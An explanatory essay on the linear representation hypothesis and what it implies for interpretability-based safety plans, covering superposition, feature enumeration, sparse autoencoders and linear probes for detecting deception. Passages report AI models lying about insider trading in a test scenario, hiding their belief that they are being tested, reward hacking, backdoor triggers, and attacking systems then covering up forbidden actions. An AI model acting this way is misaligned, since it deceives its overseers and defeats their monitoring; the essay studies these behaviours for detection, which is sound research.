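# Why the linear representation hypothesis matters for AI alignment strategy

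## What the hypothesis claims and how its versions differ

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how neural networks, the systems behind current AI models, represent concepts. On this view, a network represents a concept, such as the language of a text, as a direction in the space of its internal activations, and it represents several concepts at once by adding their directions. The idea goes back to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. The phrase caught on after researchers at the AI company Anthropic used it in a 2022 paper on small "toy" networks. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had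 used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025.

Much of interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside AI models, now relies on some form of the hypothesis, as do several plans for making AI safe. One plan is to list all of a model's features and use the list to rule out dangerous behaviour. Others are to detect deception from a model's activations, or to change its character by adding and removing directions. These plans do not all depend on the same claim, because the name "linear representation hypothesis" is used for several.

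### Activations, features and directions

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called activation space. A feature is a property or variable that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in Arabic". A direction is a vector in activation space, and how far the activations extend along it can represent how strongly a feature is present.

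Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, restated the formula from the 2022 paper in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). In slightly simplified notation it reads:

*h* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + *x*₃*w*₃ + …

Here *h* is the activation, each *w* is the direction of one feature, and each *x* is the strength of that feature on the current input. Most strengths should be zero on any given text because most features are unrelated to it. A recipe, for example, has little to do with chess or tax law.

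A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at right angles to one another, and a language model appears to need far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

The smallest example fits three features into a plane. Their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, which multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The first feature's reading is then 1, and the other two each have a reading of −0.5, although both are off. This false signal is called interference. Setting negative readings to zero, a common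 operation in neural networks, removes the interference and leaves 1, 0, 0.

With two features on, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the threshold still picks out the right pair, but at half strength. With all three on, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as if none were on. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

Researchers find and use such directions with sparse autoencoders, linear probes and steering. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A linear probe is a classifier that detects a concept from a weighted sum of activations. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

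### Some features or all of them

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the usual slogan, "networks represent features as directions", can be read in two ways. It can mean that networks represent many features linearly (the weak version) or that they represent all, or nearly all, of the features they use this way (the strong version). Smith thinks the strong version is probably false, for reasons that apply mainly to the plan to list every feature.

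Considerable evidence supports the weak version. The studies that Lee and colleagues tabulate report linear representations of film-review sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, political leaning and truthfulness, among others. These positive cases give little support to the strong version, because researchers mostly look for features they can already name. One relation can also be linear when a similar one is not. In a study by Jack Merullo and colleagues that the survey describes, a linear map worked for relations such as country to capital, whose terms often occur together in the training data, but failed for company to chief executive, whose terms rarely do. This result weakens the case for expecting a safety-relevant concept to be linear because many everyday ones are.

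One solid counterexample refutes the strict form of the strong version. The weak version is much harder to refute, as Lee and colleagues complain, because its defenders can always reply that the failed case was never among the features they meant. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers tie every claim to a particular model, a location in it, a feature and a set of test data. Researchers would also state whether they claim only that the feature can be read from the activations or also that the model uses it.

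### When a search finds nothing

The best-known test of the hypothesis began as evidence against it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict moves in Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's. The model had eight layers and a 512-dimensional activation space. Its training data consisted only of move lists from 20 million games of random legal moves, without the board or the rules. Even so, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

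Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, against 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, cut the error to 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations to match a different board, the model's moves changed to suit that board. So the model tracked the position, and the natural conclusion was that it encoded it non-linearly.

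Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, overturned that conclusion in about 20 hours of work and wrote it up as *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The fuller study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), changed only the linear probes' labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was.

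| Probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Linear probes for black and white failed, even though the activations contained the information, because the model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours". Black and White alternate, so a disc that is "mine" at one move is "yours" at the next. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe must combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which works like multiplying two signs. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot produce that product.

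Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model used the code. On 1,000 test positions, they flipped a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 using the earlier, more complicated editing method and 2.72 with no edit.

This is a success for the hypothesis, which helped researchers decide where to look when the evidence seemed to contradict it. But it also shows why the hypothesis is hard to test. A failed search may only mean that people looked for the wrong concept, so any single failure is weak evidence against linearity, and a safety team whose probe finds nothing has learned little about what the model represents.

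### One dimension or linear behaviour

Some features cannot be represented on a single line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for multidimensional features, which need more than one direction. To exclude bundles of simpler features, they required that no rotation or shift could split a feature into parts that are statistically independent or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this test because two independent one-dimensional features could represent the same information.

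To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped similar dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders and looked at the shape of the activations within each group. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, as did the months of the year.

They then tested whether models calculate with these circles, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. In these two models, the researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month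 questions correctly, so finding a representation does not show that a model can use it.

It is still unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others they could interpret, and could not tell whether the features are rare or their method missed them.

Circular features refute only the version of the hypothesis in which every feature is a single direction. Writing for Anthropic in July 2024, partly in response to this work, Olah conceded that the 2022 definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He proposed keeping the word "linear" for the second claim, which has two conditions. The first, "composition as addition", is that when two features are present, their vectors add. The second, "intensity as scaling", is that a stronger feature is a longer vector pointing the same way.

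A circle can meet both conditions if each day has its own ray from zero, with the angle identifying the day and the length measuring how strongly it is present. The measurements fit this picture fairly well. Engels and colleagues found an intensity direction alongside the circle and suggest that the whole shape is best seen as a cone. Probing also still works, because a fixed property such as "Tuesday" has its own direction. The implications for steering depend on whether adding a single vector can move an activation around the circle.

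Olah thinks much more depends on his claim that features behave linearly than on his claim that they are one-dimensional. He thinks most interpretability work could adapt with little change if many features turned out to be multidimensional. But if features do not behave linearly, he says it is "back to the drawing board" on questions such as how to think about a network's weights.

The algebra shows why. A layer multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, *M*. If the activation is a sum of features, then

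*Mh* = *x*₁(*Mw*₁) + *x*₂(*Mw*₂) + …

so the matrix acts on each feature separately, and a researcher can work out what the weights do to "Arabic" without knowing what else the text contains. If features combined in some other way, the effect of a weight on one feature would depend on all the others present, and there would be no such thing as the connection from this feature to that one.

Violations of this more serious kind exist. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models, and found that they encoded a token's position in concentric shells, like the layers of an onion. In these networks, a vector's length indicates the token's position rather than how strongly something is present, so intensity as scaling fails. Lee and colleagues list this work among the counterexamples.

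### Reading a feature and writing one

In a talk titled *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) recalled that he set out to learn whether the hypothesis was true and soon began asking what it meant. He counted at least three notions of it in the literature: parallel differences between words, successful probes, and successful steering vectors. There is no obvious reason these must coincide. Probing reads a concept out of the activations and steering writes one in, yet people often speak as though a single direction served for both.

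Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proved that the versions of the hypothesis agree under certain conditions. A language model turns the text so far into a context vector λ and has a word vector γ for each possible next word. It scores each word by the product λ·γ. The difference between two words' scores is their log odds, so the log odds of "queen" over "king" are λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the vector differences between queen and king, woman and man, and similar pairs all point the same way, their common direction is a linear probe for gender.

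Steering needs a vector in the space of contexts, such as the difference between the representations of "She is the monarch of England" and "He is the monarch of England". Adding this vector raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing unrelated choices, such as French over English. The probe and the steering vector generally differ, and they are the same only under a special way of measuring angles that puts concepts that can vary independently at right angles.

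Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the language model LLaMA-2 7B and found a common direction for all but one, the relation of a thing to its part. Steering the phrase "Long live the" toward the female direction made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. The proofs cover only a model's final layer, but probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues consider this mismatch an open problem.

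The direction along which a model writes a concept can differ from the direction that best reads it. Suppose a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). These directions overlap, but the vector (1, −1) still reads "cat" perfectly because its dot product with the "happy" direction is zero. Likewise, (0, 1) reads "happy". Adding the reading vector (1, −1) to make the text more about cats raises the "cat" reading by 2 but also lowers the "happy" reading by 1. Adding the writing vector (1, 0) raises only the "cat" reading.

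Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) found in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that adding a probe vector directly to activations, which they call a "type mismatch", disturbs concepts the experimenter meant to leave unchanged. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering vectors are stored in the same form but transform by different rules when the coordinates change. A vector's success at detecting a concept is therefore weak evidence that it will also control that concept.

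Reading also has a price in space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate linear representation, where the activation is a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a weighted sum can recover each feature's strength. They ask how many dimensions a layer needs to hold *m* features when at most *k* are active at once. Constants aside, and for a fixed tolerance of error:

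- if any decoding method is allowed, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough;
- if decoding must be linear, the layer needs at least about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*), and *k*² log *m* is enough.

Doubling the number of active features thus roughly doubles the number of dimensions required in the first case and roughly quadruples it in the second. The difference comes from interference. The false signals from *k* active features can add up, so each overlap has to shrink in proportion to 1/*k*, and the number of dimensions needed to fit *m* directions grows with *k*². But that number grows only with the logarithm of *m*, so for a fixed *k*, the number of linearly readable features a layer can hold in superposition grows exponentially with its dimensions.

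The threshold that worked in the three-vector example does not remove the lower bound. Garg and colleagues prove that the bound keeps its form when a threshold or a standard activation function follows the weighted sum. A typical sparse autoencoder reads features this way, so it could miss features packed more tightly than the linear bound allows, even if each had a direction. Such features would also be hard for the network's next layer to use in a single step, because that layer starts from weighted sums too. This is some reason to expect that training seldom produces them.

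## Listing every feature to rule out dangerous behaviour

Enumerative safety is the plan to rule out dangerous behaviour by listing every feature in a model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues made the case for it in Anthropic's paper *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and Olah restated it in an informal essay, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023).

### From tests to guarantees

A developer can test a model on many prompts to estimate how often it deceives people on similar prompts. The test can miss rare failures, because a model that deceives on one input in a million will pass a test of 10,000 random inputs 99% of the time. The estimate can also be completely wrong if the model behaves differently in situations the test leaves out, such as when it can detect that nobody is checking. Olah points out that safety requires claims like "a model will never lie", which must hold for every input.

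Nobody can check every input. But the same network processes all of them, and it has a finite number of parts. Elhage and colleagues therefore propose making claims about all the parts instead. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Find every feature that the model represents.
2. Use the weights to work out how the features affect one another. Researchers call a group of connected features that carries out some computation a circuit.
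3. Pick out the features to do with deception.
4. Show that none of them takes part in certain circuits, such as those that decide what the model tells its user.

If the list is complete, the conclusion also covers inputs nobody has thought of, because the model can use only the listed features.

A capable model will have deception features, because it needs them to follow a crime novel or recognise a scam email. Elhage and colleagues make this point in a footnote, so they aim for the subtler claim in step 4 rather than the simpler one that the model has no such features. This makes the plan more demanding, because it requires an account of how features connect as well as a list of them.

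Superposition is the main obstacle that Elhage and colleagues discuss. If each neuron (a single unit of the network) represented one feature, listing the neurons would list the features. With superposition, there are more features than neurons, and researchers cannot find them one at a time by removing each known direction. In the earlier example of three vectors in a plane, removing the direction (1, 0) reduces the other two to (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87), which cancel when both features are on. Elhage and colleagues considered training models without superposition, which they expected to make the models perform much worse, and finding the feature directions in an ordinary model after training. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt at the second approach.

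Olah called the plan a "vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working. It would also have to work for models with perhaps billions of features. He hoped that features would come in families, such as "word X in language Y", so that people could understand a huge list the way they understand a well-organised database.

### What the list has to be like

The list must be complete, since a missing feature could be one that contributes to dangerous behaviour. Each entry must be monosemantic, meaning that it represents a single concept, or nobody could reliably separate the features related to deception from the rest. The strong version of the hypothesis must also hold, because the tools for making the list detect only directions and would miss a feature that the model encodes in another way.

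The argument still mostly works if some features are multidimensional. The entry for the days of the week would be a plane instead of a line, and step 4 would have to cover every point on the circle where the days lie. But as long as features add, the weights still act on each one separately, so a finite list of lines and planes could be enough. The practical difficulty is recognising the circle as one feature. Olah noted in his 2024 update for Anthropic that such a feature can also be seen as infinitely many one-dimensional features, which would make the list infinite.

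If features did not add, the plan would fail at step 2, because there would be no fixed connections to trace.

If most features are linear but a few are not, a list of the linear features cannot guarantee that a model has no dangerous behaviour, because a claim about 99% of features does not support a claim about all of them. Researchers can still use the features they find to identify problems. Discovering that a deception feature feeds into a model's answers is important even if the list is incomplete. Smith doubts exhaustive guarantees, but he thinks that looking for features may be a perfectly good way to find examples of worrying behaviour.

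### Smith's objections

One of Smith's objections is that a dictionary can describe the activations well and still list the wrong features. He imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with six features, three for colours and three for shapes. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity might instead learn nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red circle".

The usual training method even favours this mistake, because it rewards a sparse autoencoder for accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the active entries. If the six directions are unit vectors at right angles, the activation for a red circle is "red" plus "circle", each at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single "red circle" entry, pointing along the sum, reproduces the same activation at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The wrong dictionary is therefore just as accurate and has a lower penalty.

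With ten attributes of three values each, the true list has 30 entries and the list of combinations has 59,049. A dictionary of combinations also covers only those that appeared in the training data. If the data had no green triangles, the dictionary has no entry for them, even though the model can represent them. This is a serious flaw in a guarantee meant to cover new situations.

The objection is compatible with the strong version, since all six features are linear, but it shows that a dictionary can grow without getting closer to the true list. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argued more generally that methods that look only at activations find the structure of the activations, some of which comes from the data and plays no part in the model's computation.

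Smith also objects that some features may have no meaning a person could recognise from the text. A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter. A model might also have a counter, with its own direction, that matches nothing in the text the model reads or writes. Researchers usually label a dictionary entry by looking at the texts that activate it most, which would tell them little about a counter. Smith found a milder case in small language models. Several features helped track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that activated them most suggested narrower roles.

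This problem comes from the labelling method, and researchers could avoid it by studying what each feature does in the network. But then they would have to understand the circuits before they could label the features, so the list would be much less of a shortcut.

The most damaging objection is that a model may act as if it knows something that none of its features encode. Smith takes this idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, and the reason may not be represented anywhere. A bacterium acts as if it aims to reproduce, without any internal representation of that aim. Similarly, a model's habits might combine to deceive people without any "deception" feature, and step 3 would have no feature to check.

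Olah's suggestion that safety may only need to rule out deliberate failures partly answers this objection. Deliberate deception seems to require a representation of what is true and of what the listener will believe. Smith also says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. So the objection may apply mainly to models that mislead people without anything like intent. But Olah admits that it is very unclear how to define a deliberate failure, so it is also unclear which kinds of deception the plan would cover.

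### Features too rare to find

Olah raised his own worry about completeness in the same 2024 update. Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder that found 13 million features in its model Claude, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. He called the missing features the "dark matter" of neural networks and thought that, without a breakthrough, it might be impossible to find features below a certain frequency.

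Listing every feature was meant to free safety claims from their dependence on samples, but the sparse autoencoder used to make the list also learns from a sample of text. A feature that is active on one word in a billion appears only about a thousand times in a trillion words, so the autoencoder may miss it. For most purposes, missing a feature for a particular coffee shop doesn't matter, but a feature that responds only to a secret trigger phrase is just as rare, and a safety team would especially want it on the list.

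Smith questions Olah's inference that Claude has a coffee-shop feature because it knows about a coffee shop. The inference holds only if a model must store all its knowledge as features, which is the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Enumeration is incomplete on either view, since the dictionary lacks about 99% of the features if Olah is right, and some of what the model knows could never be listed as features if Smith is right.

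### If neurons are already legible

Sparse autoencoders are needed only if individual neurons are unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued that most neurons are readable. He had helped produce the early evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

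He also retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer, but in the new version they could easily interpret 99% to 100% of them. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, rather than the mix of unrelated concepts that superposition would suggest.

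Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had put the interpretable share at about 1.7%, using an older model and weaker tools. He attributes most of the apparent mix of unrelated jobs to neurons that branch out during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the estimate includes.

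Other researchers were less impressed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far.

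Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because saying what a neuron responds to is different from explaining how millions of neurons together produce an answer.

Potts's criticism is weaker now than it was in October, because two studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers still found some neurons with several unrelated meanings.

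In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model fired in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and added the word "John" in both.

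If Cammarata is right, listing every feature becomes much easier to start. The neurons already form a finite, complete list, including those that hardly ever fire, and there is no dictionary to train. The linear representation hypothesis would also still hold, because he disputes superposition. As Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the numbers that pass from layer to layer.

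A guarantee would still be a long way off. In a model with a million neurons, 2% to 4% is 20,000 to 40,000 neurons that nobody understands. Tigges and colleagues report accuracy as an average over samples of text, and they switched off weak activations, which a guarantee would also have to cover. A list of neurons also may not be a list of concepts. Cammarata regards it as an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

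Superposition may also persist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models need it much more in the shared activations that pass between layers than in the neurons, where the interference would be too harmful. If so, the neurons would be readable while the shared activations, which probes and steering usually work on, would still be in superposition.

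### What the laboratories did

By the time of Cammarata's essay, Google DeepMind had already given up complete understanding as its main goal. In September 2025 the podcast host Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". That December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, whose co-authors included Engels and Smith. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest method that might work first, and measure its progress on concrete tasks.

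One reason was disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, including the team's own. Google DeepMind named several obstacles:

- Superposition makes features hard to separate, especially when it extends across layers.
- Sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave a significant error in their reconstructions, which "shows no signs of going away".
- Networks repair themselves: when researchers disable one part, others compensate, which blurs the result of the experiment.
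- Models increasingly work over many steps and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain than a single pass through the network.

The team had also found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods on several practical tasks. Newer models showed behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested. The team thought the strongest argument was that the new approach seemed to make a difference. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda said that fully reverse-engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception was a "pretty narrow" idea of how the field could help.

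The list of obstacles does not include doubts about linearity. The persistent reconstruction error could come from non-linear features, but it could equally come from rare features or flaws in the method, and the team does not say which. Several of the simple methods the team recommends, such as linear probes and steering vectors, rely on the weak version of the hypothesis.

Anthropic, where the plan began, made a similar change more gradually. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

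Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. None of these reasons concerns linearity. He wants more monitoring of models' internal activations, which requires a reliable way to detect the features that matter but not a complete list of features.

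## Detecting deception from a model's activations

Detecting deception requires much less than listing every feature, because a developer only needs to know when a model is deceiving someone and can ignore everything else the model represents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines the target as strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. A model that is simply mistaken is not deceptive in this sense.

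### How a deception probe works

The usual proposal is a linear probe. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect passages in which a model is honest and passages in which it is deceptive, label them, and record the model's activations at one layer.
2. Fit a direction *p* so that the dot product *p*·*h* is high when the activation *h* comes from a deceptive passage and low when it comes from an honest one.
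3. Run the probe on ordinary text, where deception should be rare, and set the alarm threshold so that few of these passages exceed it.
4. Test the probe on situations unlike the ones in the training passages.

A probe's alarm threshold matters because even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of the deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. In a million replies, it would catch 95 of the 100 deceptions and raise almost 10,000 false alarms. Such a probe is useful as a quick first filter before a slower check, but an alarm doesn't prove that the model lied.

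The last step matters because a layer has thousands of dimensions, so some direction will separate almost any few hundred passages, however they are labeled. Success on the training passages therefore shows very little.

The method needs only one concept that a weighted sum can recover, so the weak version of the hypothesis is enough. The model does not need a feature for deception itself. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that it would help a lie detector to have a feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones, regardless of who makes them.

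Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tried this approach in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). In one of its tests, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe it, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If the bot trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can confess or lie.

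Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert to probes", which he called really simple and really boring, but effective. Researchers have since applied probes to related problems. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal when a model cheats on a task to get a reward.

### A plain probe against a feature dictionary

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, a detector built from a few dictionary entries should work better in new situations than a probe that can use any direction. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this prediction in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained detectors for harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller models. Harmful intent is different from deception, but a safety team would want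 to monitor it too.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its rules. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were absent from the training set.

The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The plain linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single dictionary entry could not fit the training set. Combinations of about 20 entries did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Further training of the sparse autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The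 team also notes that Apollo found plain probes better than probes on dictionary entries at detecting deception.

The formula for linear features suggests how this could happen. If *h* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + …, then

*p*·*h* = *x*₁(*p*·*w*₁) + *x*₂(*p*·*w*₂) + …

so a plain probe can draw on every feature at once, each with its own weight. "Harmful intent" may be a blend of many features, such as violence, secrecy and the style of a jailbreak, with no direction of its own. A dictionary could then list every ingredient correctly, and still no short selection of entries would reproduce the blend.

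The dictionary may also have missed useful information. When the researchers ran a linear probe on the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered mainly on new prompts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more basic failure on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

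The experiment therefore supports the weak version of the hypothesis but does not settle the strong version. A weighted sum can recover harmful intent, but this does not show that harmful intent is one of the model's own features. The dictionary's poor performance also does not show that any feature is non-linear.

Sam Marks of Anthropic disputed the team's conclusion about sparse autoencoders. He told Nanda that even a perfect dictionary might not beat a plain probe here, because the experiment actually tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts. Nanda replied that he would have accepted a narrow loss, but that such a large gap implied the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's argument fits the algebra better, since a blend of many features would produce a large gap even with a perfect dictionary.

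The dictionary did help the team find a flaw in the dataset. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to detect question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before training the final probes, so the dictionary contributed to the plain probe's success. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws.

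### If deception is not linear

Suppose a model stores two features on one axis. The sign of the activation along that axis gives the language of the conversation, and its size shows whether the model is being honest.

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 2 |
| French | −1 | −2 |

A linear probe on this axis can only compare the number with a threshold. If all its training passages are in English, a threshold of 1.5 separates the honest ones from the deceptive ones. In French the same probe misses every deception, because deceptive passages score −2, which is below the threshold. It also raises no false alarms that might alert anyone to the problem. Adding French passages to the training set doesn't help much. The honest and deceptive averages are both zero across the two languages, and no threshold correctly classifies more than three of the four combinations of language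 and honesty.

A non-linear probe can square the number, which gives 1 for honesty and 4 for deception in both languages. So researchers can still detect deception if they have labelled examples from both languages. Non-linear probes likewise decoded Othello-GPT's board state when researchers were still training linear probes on the wrong concept.

A powerful probe may compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. If a reply contradicts facts stated in the prompt, for example, a large network trained on the activations could learn to compare the two and detect a falsehood, even if the model never registered one. Such a probe evaluates the text itself, so it would be least useful when an outside reader cannot tell that the reply is false, which is when access to the model's own assessment matters most. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations,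 so it can compute much less. When it succeeds in new situations, it is more likely that the model had already worked out the answer. This is a good reason to try simple probes first, even for someone who doubts that all features are linear.

Different deceptions may also have nothing in common inside the model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda expect this of the simpler, reflex-like kinds. Their extreme case is a model consisting of a huge table of stored replies. Some of the replies might deceive people, but nothing in the table would mark them as deceptive, so no probe, linear or not, could learn from some of them to recognise the rest.

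Non-linearity is a bigger problem when nobody suspects that the model represents a concept, and so nobody has labels for it. Sparse autoencoders can suggest concepts without labels, but they are designed to find directions. An autoencoder trained on the axis in the table would probably have one feature for English and one for French, with 1 and 2 as weak and strong cases of each, and no feature for deception.

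At least one newer method describes activations in words instead of looking for directions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding, which does not guarantee a truthful description, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

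### Finding true examples of deception

A deception probe needs accurately labelled examples, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers do not yet have them. Whether a reply is deceptive depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and both are hard to establish.

One difficulty is telling strategic deception from a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to, while a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but the model may have learned only a response to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything.

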